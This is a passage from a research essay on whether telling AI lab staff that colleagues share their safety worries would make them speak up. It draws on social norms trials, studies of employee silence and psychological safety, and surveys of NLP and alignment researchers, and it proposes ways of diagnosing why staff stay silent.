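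### Beliefs move further than behaviour

*Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students* (Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues, 2015) reviews the student trials for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covers 70 studies with 44,958 students. Most gave each student personal feedback, by post, online or face to face, rather than putting up posters.

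The table shows the main pooled effects, with 95% confidence intervals. All are reductions, measured in standard deviations. The row on perceptions covers only online feedback, while the other rows combine all delivery methods.

| Outcome | Up to 3 months | 4 months or more |
|---|---|---|
| How much students thought their peers drank | 0.51 (0.31 to 0.71) | 0.34 (0.11 to 0.57) |
| How much they drank | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.19) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |
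| Binge drinking | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.24) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Highest blood alcohol level | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.33) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.17) |

Beliefs about peers changed roughly four times as much as drinking did, and the effects on drinking were smaller in the longer follow-ups. Different sets of studies lie behind each figure, so these comparisons are rough. (The same thing happens with food. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a researcher's blog post, describes online experiments in which learning about trends towards meatless eating changed people's beliefs about the trend but hardly changed their own preferences, with a $d$ of 0.07.)

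The later effect amounts to 12.8 drinks a week instead of 13.7. Foxcroft and colleagues judged this too small to matter in practice. They also suspected that it might not be real, because the students reported their own drinking and nearly always knew which group they were in. In another review they cite, participants who knew their group exaggerated effects by 0.56 standard deviations on average, far more than enough to produce every effect in the bottom three rows. A lab will have the same problem if it tells staff that everybody wants them to speak up, then asks them a week later whether they have become more willing to do so. Counting the concerns they actually raise would be safer.

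The review included only three trials of poster campaigns, so they contribute little to these figures. One large American trial found an effect, but another large American trial and a smaller Welsh one did not. *New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a blog post on a website that promotes the approach, called the small number unfortunate. Three trials are too few to show that all such campaigns fail, but the results aren't very encouraging. The American government's guide for colleges, *Conduct campus-wide social norms campaign*, puts the strategy in its "lower effectiveness" category.

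### How accurate information can backfire

An ineffective correction wastes some time and money, but corrections can also do harm, even when every figure in them is true.

One danger is that people who are already doing better than average will relax when they learn this. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and hung notes on their doors giving each household's daily use and the neighbourhood average. Households above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day. Those below it increased theirs by 0.89, from 10.38 to 11.27, which cancelled out much of the saving.

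On half of the notes, the researchers also drew a smiling face for low use or a frowning one for high use. Low users who got a smiling face increased their use by only 0.24 kilowatt-hours, which could easily be chance. Heavy users who got a frown still cut back. The faces added an injunctive norm to the descriptive one by showing approval or disapproval of how much people used.

Schultz and colleagues had no group without notes, and a household with an unusually low reading one fortnight will tend to use more the next, with or without a note. That drift should have affected households whose notes had smiling faces just as much, so the comparison between the two kinds of note is more trustworthy. The evidence for a difference between them is weak at the first follow-up, where the published figures imply a p-value of about 0.15, and stronger three weeks after the second note, where the p-value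 is about 0.04. The experiment is good evidence that learning the average can lead high users to cut back and low users to use more, but somewhat weaker evidence that adding a smiling face prevents that increase.

Norms campaigns fail partly because people misjudge the norm in different directions. Schultz and colleagues cite estimates that between a fifth and nearly half of students *underestimate* how much their peers drink, so an accurate poster tells them that their peers drink more than they thought. Campo and Cameron (2006) showed such messages to students at two universities in *Differential Effects of Exposure to Social Norms Campaigns*. Most students moved their estimates towards the published figure, but their attitudes to their own drinking didn't always change in the desired direction. At an AI lab, an engineer who raises eight concerns a year might learn that the average is one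 and conclude that she raises too many.

Correcting a misperceived norm may also lead people to leave the work to others. Davide Cantoni and colleagues tested this among university students in Hong Kong in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019). Before a march against the government, they asked students whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, they told some of the students how many others planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that it would be lower became more likely to. Most accounts of pluralistic ignorance would predict the opposite, because they hold that people gain courage from learning that others are with them.

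Both things could happen at once in a lab. Game theorists have a simple model of the problem, called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that $n$ people know about a fault and that one report is enough to get it fixed. Speaking up costs the speaker $c$, and the repair is worth a larger amount, $b$, to each of them. If they all reason in the same way, each one stays silent with a probability of $(c/b)^{1/(n-1)}$, and the chance that nobody speaks is

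$$P(\text{silence}) = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If the cost of speaking up is a fifth of the benefit and two people know about the fault, the chance that neither speaks is 4%. If eight people know, as in the engineer's release meeting, the chance that all stay silent rises to about 16%, because each is counting on the others. But a correction may also persuade them that speaking up is less risky than they feared. If the cost falls to a twentieth of the benefit, the chance of silence among eight people is about 3%. Real people don't calculate like this, but the model shows why the same survey result could help in one team and hurt in another. It helps if it reduces fear more than it increases the temptation to wait.

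A correction can also make bad behavior look normal. Perkins criticized campaigns that warn students how many of their classmates binge drink for this reason. His evidence is weaker than the evidence for the other two dangers, and consists mainly of his experience with colleges and a correlation in his later survey, where information about alcohol was sometimes associated with worse misperceptions. Still, the mistake is easy to make at work. If a security team emails everyone that 40% of staff clicked on last month's fake phishing link, it intends to alarm them, but the email may reassure those who clicked.

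### Why some reviews are more positive

Several reviews of messages to health workers have found small benefits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite one by Tang and colleagues (2021), in which comparing clinicians with their peers improved clinical behaviour by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.08). For prescribing, the effect of norm messages was 0.11 (0.09 to 0.13). These intervals are narrow and well above zero, so they seem at first to contradict the 2025 result.

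Papakonstantinou and colleagues differ from the earlier reviews mainly in adjusting for publication bias. Before the adjustment, their results were broadly similar. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out this bias, because it only allows for chance in the studies that reviewers can find, not for unpublished ones. Some of the earlier reviews also missed recent failures. One was an English trial that sent letters to medical practices whose antibiotic prescribing was rising. The letters had an effect of 0.00 a year later. Another review of antibiotic prescribing included studies that weren't randomised.

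If the adjustment is too harsh, the true effect may be nearer to 0.1 than to zero. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the average effect is very small or zero, and neither has evidence that a typical message changes behaviour much. For a lab, whether the average is 0.01 or 0.1 matters less than whether its own situation is typical.

### Whether health is a good guide to speaking up

Evidence on eating and health screening may not predict how well correcting misperceived norms would work in AI labs, where the effect could be larger or smaller. People eat too much or skip screening appointments for many reasons unrelated to their peers, such as hunger, habit or a dislike of clinics, and correcting their beliefs about other people leaves those reasons in place. If an engineer keeps quiet only because she thinks she is alone, a correction could remove her only reason for silence.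 That would be grounds for expecting a larger effect on speaking up than on eating or screening.

Student drinking, though, should have been a favourable case too. Students drink together, they overestimate how much their peers drink, and many drink partly to fit in. If a correction produces only a very small change there, a lab would need its own evidence before expecting a larger one. None of these reviews measured whether people raised concerns at work, so they can't show that a correction would fail to encourage it. But their results make it unwise to assume that accurate information will be enough, and a single lab would find it hard to detect an effect that small.

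The average effect also doesn't show whether a correction reaches the person in a lab who has an important safety concern. Going from the 10 reports to 11 is a small increase, but the eleventh might be about a dangerous model. For a public health agency, one more person eating vegetables is worth about as much as any other, whereas safety concerns vary enormously in importance.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues found some interventions that worked but couldn't explain why. Sarah Lynn Flecke, one of the team, told the University of Innsbruck that future research should ask whether success depends on the gap between the perceived norm and the actual one. Most of the studies did not measure that gap.

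## Finding out why staff stay silent

Telling the engineer in the release meeting that seven colleagues share her doubt will help only if she kept quiet because she thought she was alone. She might have other reasons. She might be afraid of her manager, or think the release will go ahead whatever she says. She might feel it isn't her place to question a senior researcher, not want to embarrass a team lead she likes, or not trust her own reading of the test result. Research on why employees speak up or stay silent contains evidence for all of these other reasons, and less evidence for the mistaken belief that a norm correction is meant to fix.

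### The reasons people give

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. All but six had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. Fifteen said they couldn't bring up the performance of a colleague or boss, 14 said this of problems with how the organisation worked, and eight of ethical or fairness issues.

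The table shows why they kept quiet. Most people gave more than one reason. The last column is a judgement about each reason, not a finding of the study.

| Reason for silence | People (out of 40) | Could learning colleagues' views help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 13 | Partly, if it reassures people that they have understood the problem |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 12 | Yes, if colleagues are more sympathetic than people think |
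| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 12 | Only if it is less hostile than people think |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 | Yes for relationships with peers, less so with bosses |
| Speaking up would make no difference | 10 | Only if managers respond to numbers |
| Fear of losing a job or promotion | 9 | Probably not |
| Not wanting to upset someone or get them into trouble | 8 | Probably not |
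| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 | Probably not |

None of the eight categories is a belief that colleagues disagreed. The researchers built the categories from what people told them, so that reason should have appeared if many had given it. But such a belief may be part of the fear of being labeled. A woman at an investment bank said that power there depended on whether people saw you as "agreeable and easy to work with." She could easily have been wrong about how many colleagues would think less of her for objecting. The label mattered to interviewees because they expected a "troublemaker" to lose colleagues' trust, then their cooperation, and eventually the ability to do the job well.

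This was a small and fairly young group recalling events from memory, so the exact counts don't matter much. The study's headline figure has also been misquoted. *“Prestige Tax”*, a forum post recruiting junior AI safety researchers for a survey, cites the study as finding that 85% of employees withheld important information because they feared the social consequences, but 85% is the share who had ever felt unable to raise an issue, for any reason. A lab that relied on the misquoted version might try to reassure people who weren't afraid but had given up on raising issues.

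### When everybody already knows

The interviews also provide more direct evidence against pluralistic ignorance as the explanation. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that coworkers also knew about the issue and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. Milliken and colleagues included people in the 26 only if they gave some evidence, such as remarks that coworkers had made in private. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," said a woman at an internet consulting firm, where many of her coworkers quit instead.

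In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken compare this kind of workplace to a version of the emperor's new clothes in which staff whisper behind closed doors that the chief executive is naked, but only the foolish or naive say so in public. Staff there already know that their colleagues have noticed, so they would learn nothing new from a survey reporting that 95% of them had.

Some of the 26 may still have misjudged their colleagues. A person can know that three friends agree with her but wrongly assume that the rest of the company doesn't, or know that everyone sees the problem but underestimate how many would back her if she raised it. Milliken and colleagues couldn't check these beliefs because they interviewed individuals rather than whole teams. But if a lab's staff complain freely to each other, as they do at many companies, the lab shouldn't assume that silent people think they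 are alone in their concerns.

### Unspoken rules about bosses

Some silence comes from habits that people barely notice. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, began with interviews at a large high-tech company. (Edmondson later put the number at more than 230 employees, in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, although Business Psychology gives 190.) They then used a survey to check whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs, and in two further studies developed questionnaires to measure five of them:

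- A boss who helped create something will take criticism of it personally.
- You shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of other people.
- Speaking up is bad for your career.

These beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other known influences. People who hold them don't necessarily feel afraid. In a passage that Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes, Detert and Edmondson write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." That would help explain why the employees they interviewed held back good ideas as well as bad news.

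The rule about solid data is especially awkward for an AI lab, because the earliest sign that a model is dangerous may be one strange test result that nobody can yet explain. An employee who waits to speak up until she has a proper analysis may still be working on it when the lab releases the model.

People seem to pick up some of these rules at work. Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations for *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Members of the same team tended to hold similar rules, and these rules helped explain their motives for silence even after accounting for how they saw their manager's openness and the company's climate. Knoll and colleagues suggest that teams learn the rules from shared experiences, such as watching how a manager reacts to a challenging remark, and eventually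 stop thinking about them. Their data couldn't show this happening over time.

If that account is right, asking people why they kept quiet will miss part of the answer, since they may not realise that the rule influenced them. Their answers about how often they speak up may also be inaccurate. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) found that the rules predicted employees' reports of how much they spoke up far better than they predicted supervisors' reports. Supervisors may not notice everything, or people who believe in keeping quiet may exaggerate how quiet they are.

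A norm correction could still help with some of these rules, because several are claims about managers that a lab can check. Suppose staff think managers only want to hear about a problem once someone has a solution, but 90% of managers would rather hear about it immediately. The lab could then tell staff that they have misperceived the norm. However, managers may overestimate how open they are to bad news. If they say they welcome it but punish the people who bring it, staff had judged them correctly.

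### Safe teams and powerful bosses

Much of the research on fear at work uses the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error, without being punished. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) measured it at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, asking whether they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team."

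Teams that felt safer also did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. The correlation was 0.80 when team members rated their own behaviour and 0.60 when managers outside the team rated it (1 would be a perfect correlation). The lower figure is more trustworthy, because people who like their team may give it high marks for everything.

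Psychological safety may not have caused all of this. A team that discusses its mistakes without terrible consequences will come to feel safer, so the influence could run both ways. Edmondson didn't intervene to test this. She also measured a broader set of behaviors than raising safety concerns, and a team can be excellent at asking customers for feedback and still never challenge its boss.

In her data, about 39% of the variation in people's answers about safety came from differences between teams, so a company-wide average from a lab survey could hide how much teams differ. In an earlier study of hospitals, she had found a nurse on one team who was never afraid to report a drug error, while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said "You get put on trial!"

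A team can also score low on psychological safety either because colleagues are as harsh as everyone thinks or because forgiving colleagues are needlessly afraid of each other. The survey doesn't distinguish between the two, because it measured whether people expected their team to hold a mistake against them, not whether the team really would. Only the second kind of team has a misperceived norm, and telling the first kind what its members really think would make things worse.

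Edmondson suggests that people will admit errors if they believe the team won't reject them and can make good use of the information. The evidence for the second condition was mixed. After she accounted for safety, confidence in the team's abilities still predicted the outside managers' ratings, but not the members' own.

Burris et al. (2022) argue that employees speak up largely to get problems fixed, so it matters whether the person they tell can fix them. In one field study, the link between speaking up and an employee's performance depended on whether they spoke to a boss or a peer, and on how competent that person was. For an engineer who wants to delay a launch, the support of 80 colleagues may matter less than the support of the person who sets the date.

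Rank also affects whether staff speak up. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that they found feeling powerless plays a key role in silence. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* adds that the effect was significantly weaker among people who thought their supervisor was open to input. This is mildly encouraging for an AI lab, because supervisors can become more open without a change to the formal hierarchy.

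### Doubting your own judgement

Self-doubt is the rival explanation for silence most closely tied to beliefs about peers. Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance* describes a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people filled in questionnaires while steam that looked like smoke came through a wall vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. In groups of three, only 38% did so within six minutes, by which time the room was too smoky to read the questionnaires. In interviews afterwards, people said they had been reluctant to look anxious and had watched the others for signs of alarm.

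The experiment is unusually relevant because it recorded whether people reported a possible danger, while most of the workplace studies recorded what people said about themselves. Other people's calm can persuade someone that unexplained smoke is harmless, but it would be unlikely to do so if flames were visible. A lab should therefore expect this kind of silence more over puzzling test results than over blatant violations of a security rule. The experiment doesn't show how fear of harming one's career affects reporting, because participants were among strangers and faced no such risk.

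Psychological safety may help staff speak up even when they aren't confident in what they know. Edmondson's article in HR Magazine describes research by Enno Siemsen and colleagues at several American companies that found this effect.

Simply Psychology also describes a correction that is more relevant to speaking up than most. Many men privately support gender equality and would confront sexist behaviour, but underestimate how many other men agree. In 2022, De Souza and Schmader showed men accurate figures, which increased their willingness to act as allies. Making people more willing to act is easier than getting them to have an awkward conversation with a colleague, so this is only modest support for the idea that a correction would get people to object at work.

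There is even less evidence on actual behaviour at work. Edmondson, Detert and Edmondson, and Knoll and colleagues all studied how often people spoke up, or why they didn't, without trying to change it. Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022) reviewed 158 papers published between 2014 and 2021, and deliberately left out whistleblowing and concerns that people share only with peers. That definition of voice is sensible, but staff find out what their colleagues think by talking to peers, so the review offers little evidence on how misperceptions form or end.

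Morrison's earlier review, *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014), notes that psychological safety is more strongly linked to pointing out problems than to making suggestions. A lab that measures success by counting entries in the suggestion box could miss whether staff are pointing out problems, which is what it most needs them to do.

### Company directors

Westphal and Bednar provide the best evidence that misjudging colleagues can silence people at work. Their survey supported the argument that directors of struggling companies keep quiet partly because they underestimate how much their colleagues share their doubts. They also found that boards where this happened were less likely to change a failing strategy.

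The finding that friendships protect boards from pluralistic ignorance is unexpected, because silence on boards is often blamed on groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group avoid disagreeing. The psychologist Benoît Monin told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he found this the most thought-provoking part of the research. He and the researchers concluded that social ties can make people more or less willing to express doubts, and that nobody yet knows when they have each effect. A lab therefore can't assume from a team's friendliness that its members will, or won't, voice their doubts.

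Westphal and Bednar didn't correct the directors' beliefs, so they couldn't show that a correction would make directors speak up. Directors also stay silent for other reasons. The economist Nadya Malenko cites a 1989 survey by Lorsch and MacIver in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority position, partly because they feared looking uninformed. A correction wouldn't help directors who really were in the minority.

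### Staff who really are outnumbered

Worried staff at AI labs may be in the minority too. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay about why companies might take risks that their staff wouldn't choose, suggests several causes other than misjudging peers. A company may hire people who already think the risk is acceptable. It may replace anyone who objects, so that objecting achieves nothing unless many people do it together. Or it may divide up information so that nobody sees the whole danger. If three teams each know only one of the three facts needed to recognise a problem, everyone surveyed will truthfully say they aren't worried.

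The essay offers these as possibilities, not findings. One commenter, who works at OpenAI, thinks selective hiring is "very real" because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and others leave under the stress. He doubts that compartmentalised information explains much, and says people don't really get fired for caring about extinction risk. He guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't take that risk seriously.

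That is one employee's guess about what his colleagues think. Research on pluralistic ignorance has often found such guesses to be wrong, though this one could be right. Even someone who dismisses extinction risk may worry about a particular release, so a lab would need to ask about both.

Another commenter points out that many staff have thought about the danger and decided it would be worse if a less careful company got ahead. They may be wrong about that, but they aren't misjudging what their colleagues think, so correcting misperceived norms would give them no reason to object.

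### How the cause changes the result

A toy model with invented numbers shows how much depends on the cause. Suppose that a person speaks up if

$$pV > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that someone heeds her, $V$ is how much she values success, and $c$ is what speaking costs her personally. Let $q$ be the share of colleagues she believes would support her, and suppose that

$$V = 10, \qquad p = 0.1 + 0.3q, \qquad c = 3 - 2q$$

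In other words, support makes her both more likely to succeed and less likely to suffer for trying.

If she believes that 30% of her colleagues would support her, $p$ is 0.19. The benefit of speaking is then 1.9 to her and the harm is 2.4, so the balance is −0.5 and she stays quiet. A survey then convinces her that the true figure is 70%. $p$ rises to 0.31, the benefit rises to 3.1 and the harm falls to 1.6, so the balance is +1.5 and she speaks.

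The next table compares this with two cases in which her beliefs change just as much but one of the other numbers stays fixed. In the first, managers ignore concerns however many people share them. In the second, she would lose her equity (her shares in the company) by speaking up, and her colleagues' sympathy can't replace it.

| Situation | Balance at $q = 0.3$ | Balance at $q = 0.7$ | Support she must expect before she speaks |
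|---|---|---|---|
| Support affects both $p$ and $c$ | −0.5 | +1.5 | More than 40% |
| Managers ignore concerns ($p$ fixed at 0.1) | −1.4 | −0.6 | She never speaks |
| She would lose equity ($c$ fixed at 3.5) | −1.6 | −0.4 | More than about 83% |

In the last two cases, the correction makes her feel considerably better about speaking up, but she still doesn't do it. If the lab only asked staff how willing they were to raise concerns, it might see an improvement and conclude that the correction had worked.

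In the first case, she doesn't have to believe the survey completely. Months later, the Saudi charts had closed only about 30% of the gap in the husbands' beliefs. A similar shift would take her from 30% to 42%, just over the threshold. If she started out slightly more pessimistic, she would fall short of it.

Fixing the other problem can make a correction work. If the lab reduced the fixed cost in the equity case from 3.5 to 3, she would speak at $q = 0.7$, with 0.1 to spare. She would still keep quiet at $q = 0.3$, so in this example she needs both the protection and the correction.

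In the model, self-doubt lowers $V$. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that she has understood the test result, success is worth 5 to her instead of 10. If she believes that 70% of colleagues would support her, the balance is then −0.05. But learning that colleagues noticed the same problem should also make her more confident that it is real. If her confidence rises to 80%, the balance rises to about +0.9. A correction probably helps more with self-doubt than with any other rival cause.

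The model leaves out the temptation to let somebody else speak up, which grows as $q$ rises. It also assumes that each extra supporter makes speaking a little less risky, which isn't true if an employee fears only her manager.

### Questions that separate the causes

Asking staff whether they feel comfortable speaking up won't reveal much about why they don't. Milliken and colleagues asked people to describe a specific occasion, say what held them back, and predict what would have happened if they had spoken. Detert and Edmondson's interviews also covered occasions when people did speak up. That comparison is valuable, because a reason that was equally present both times can't explain the difference by itself. An investigator at a lab could combine these approaches:

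1. *Think of a safety concern you raised in the past year and one you didn't. What was different?* If the concerns were similar but went to different managers, the managers are probably the reason.
2. *What did you expect to happen if you raised it, and who would have done it?* "Nothing" suggests futility. "My manager would have remembered it at my review" suggests fear of punishment, and "It would have made her look bad" suggests loyalty.
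3. *How many people on your team did you think shared the concern, and how did you know?* Someone who inferred that she was alone from a quiet meeting may well be wrong. Someone who discussed it with six of them over lunch probably isn't.
4. *How sure were you that you had understood the problem?* A low answer suggests self-doubt, especially if she became less sure after seeing that others were calm.
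5. *Would you think less of a colleague who delayed a release over an uncertain result? Would most of your colleagues?* If few people say yes to the first part and many say yes to the second, the team has a misperceived norm.
6. *What happened to the last person who raised something like this?* The investigator should check the answer against records. One reader of the essay on irresponsible companies suggests finding out how many people who expressed serious disagreements were still on the same team two years later.

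If staff are asked directly whether they would have spoken had they known that others agreed, many will say yes because it sounds better than admitting to fear or indifference. A safer method is to give each person one written scenario about a troubling test result and ask what they would do. Some versions, assigned at random, would say that most of the team shares the concern, some that the release lead has delayed a launch before, and some that staff can report anonymously. If only the first statement changes people's answers, mistaken beliefs about colleagues are a plausible cause of silence. This method works even if people don't know what influences them, although they are still only predicting their own behaviour.

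Westphal suggests a remedy for boards that could also test why lab staff stay silent. Before a decision, everyone anonymously writes down its pros and cons, and the leader reads the concerns aloud. Suppose a release lead tries this and eight of twelve staff write that they are worried. If people then start discussing their doubts, they may have been silent because they thought they were alone, though the lead's willingness to read the concerns out could also have reassured them. If they still say nothing, they probably have another reason.

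## Measuring what AI lab staff think and what they believe their colleagues think

If interviews suggest that people at a lab stayed silent because each thought nobody else was worried, the lab still has to find out whether others were worried. It can ask staff how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are, then compare the answers. But a survey like this can easily show a large gap where none exists.

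### Running the survey

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, provide a good model. They surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models came from. A lab could follow much the same steps, with a few changes:

1. Decide exactly whose views count. Michael and colleagues chose people who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. A lab might choose everyone who worked in research or engineering on 1 March. If the survey just says "your colleagues", one person will picture her team and another will picture the whole company.
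2. Ask for each person's own view. The NLP researchers could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, but they could reply that the question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough.
3. Ask each person to guess the group's answer. The NLP survey offered five ranges, such as 20–40%, and counted each guess as the middle of its range. This is quick but crude, since someone who correctly puts a true figure of 17% in the lowest range counts as having guessed 10%. A lab would do better to ask for a number out of 100, with a small prize for the closest guess, as in the Riyadh trial.
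4. Compare the average guess with the true figure, and look at how widely the guesses vary.
5. Repeat the comparison for different teams and levels of seniority.

An accurate average prediction can hide many people who are wrong. For example, 41% of the researchers agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average prediction was about right, but 31% of the researchers had predicted that no more than a fifth would agree. In a lab, people like that would have the most to learn from a correction, and a survey that reported only averages would miss them.

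Seniority matters because staff may misjudge one group and not another. Suppose a lab asks whether people would think less of a colleague who delayed a release over an uncertain result. Among engineers, 15% say yes, but staff guess 45%. Among managers, 40% say yes, and staff guess 42%. Staff greatly overestimate disapproval among engineers but are nearly right about managers. A single company-wide figure would mostly reflect the engineers, who outnumber the managers, and would reassure staff who have good reason to worry about what their managers think.

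The order of the questions can also affect the answers. An engineer who has just said that she is worried may give a higher estimate of her colleagues' worry than if she had been asked about them first. Prentice and Miller varied the order in one of their Princeton studies, and a lab could do the same by asking half its staff about their colleagues first.

### How well AI researchers know each other's views

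The NLP survey ran in May and June 2022, and 327 people in the target group completed it. They had spent years reading each other's papers and arguing online, but they misjudged each other's views badly on some questions. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% | +30 |
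| Researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% | −29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | −23 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | +22 |
| Most published research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | −19 |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | −14 |
| It is unethical to release a system that is easy to misuse | 59% | 57% | −2 |

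Only one of these rows looks like pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, where a majority thinks it is a minority. Two thirds of the researchers thought most work in their field was scientifically dubious, but on average they predicted that slightly less than half would say so. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may keep quiet in public, or that people may hear them but assume they are unrepresentative. On scaling, the researchers correctly predicted that most of their peers would disagree, but greatly underestimated the size of that majority.

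The researchers gave these opinions before ChatGPT came out, and many may have changed their minds since. The survey is still useful evidence of how well people in a technical field judge their peers.

Respondents seemed to judge their colleagues' views well on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and the predicted share was also near half. This is weak evidence of insight, because someone guessing 50% with no knowledge of their colleagues' views would have come almost as close.

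A later survey by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, is closer to the subject of AI safety. It covered roughly 125 alignment researchers, whose work is meant to make AI systems do what people intend. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of them through a post on the forum LessWrong. The respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and people from many smaller organisations.

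Most of these researchers didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought that their peers did. They also predicted that the community would see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, when it leaned fairly strongly the other way. And they overestimated how much their peers prized high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. Yet they were impressively accurate about which research directions their peers found promising. A researcher's choice of project is visible to everyone, so perhaps that was easier to judge than her private expectations about AGI. (The forecasts are as dated as the NLP opinions, since nobody should take a five-year forecast from early 2024 as the community's view today.)

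The wording of the survey run by the company AE Studio makes the exact size of these errors hard to judge. People rated how far they agreed with "I think X", then how far they agreed that the community believed X. If 60% of a community believes something and everyone knows this, they could all reasonably tick "somewhat agree" when asked whether the community believes it. A chart would then show 60% agreement next to 100% predicted agreement, although nobody had made a mistake. This can't easily explain the result on AGI, because the community leaned the opposite way from what people predicted, but it is a good reason to ask people what percentage of the community they think believes X.

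In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They also asked participants to predict the median (middle) answer in their own expert group, and participants' pay depended partly on the accuracy of these predictions. On the question of how much of the public would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one, no group mispredicted its median answer by a statistically significant amount.

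The 18 experts in AI research and policy underestimated how likely their own group thought it was that digital minds would exist by 2040. Their median probability was 50%, but on average they predicted it would be 32% (p = 0.01). Philosophers and other academic specialists were only about two points off. The seven professional forecasters overestimated their group's median, predicting 30% when it was 15%, though seven people are too few to conclude much.

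Caviola and Saad suggest that social pressure may keep experts from voicing short timelines, much like in the silent release meeting. But they also suggest that the survey may have attracted people with unusually short timelines, in which case the predictions might have been accurate for the profession as a whole, just not for those who replied. The gaps could also be due to chance. Caviola and Saad report eight p-values for these comparisons, and even if there were no real gaps, there would be about an 8% chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.01.

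These surveys give a lab little basis for predicting what its own survey would find. The alignment researchers thought their peers expected AGI sooner than those peers actually did, while the AI experts underestimated their peers' confidence about digital minds. Staff at a lab might therefore underestimate or overestimate how worried their colleagues are about a release. If they overestimate it, publishing the true level of concern would leave the worried staff feeling more alone.

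Another reason for caution is that the questions were mostly about AI and AI research. None of the results above concerns the belief that probably matters most to the engineer, which is what her colleagues would think of someone who raised a concern.

### What AI workers have reported

Two surveys deal more directly with silence among people who work on AI. One comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better employee protection. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core survey takes about five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. It covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how their employers evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. An ethics board at Coventry University has approved the survey, and AIWI plans to publish a report.

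These are the right people to ask, but it is difficult to check who they are without identifying them. AIWI's methods include asking about trivial details that only insiders would know and looking for contradictory answers. It also promises not to collect metadata, yet says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch fakes. It may mean two different kinds of metadata, but employees anxious enough to need the promise are also the most likely to notice the discrepancy.

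Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to produce results for a particular lab. They are also volunteers, and people with bad experiences have more reason to volunteer. The results should be a good guide to what kinds of obstacles exist, but a less reliable guide to how common they are. AIWI's listed topics don't include estimates of what colleagues think, so it isn't clear that the survey could reveal a misperceived norm.

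The other survey, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

The question grouped "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns together, so a researcher who hides evidence that a model can help build a weapon counts the same as a salesperson who doesn't mention that the demo gets dates wrong. "AI workers" could also mean staff at OpenAI or people who add chatbots to insurance websites. We can't tell whether the 82% applies to AI labs without knowing how many people answered, where they worked and how the survey reached them.

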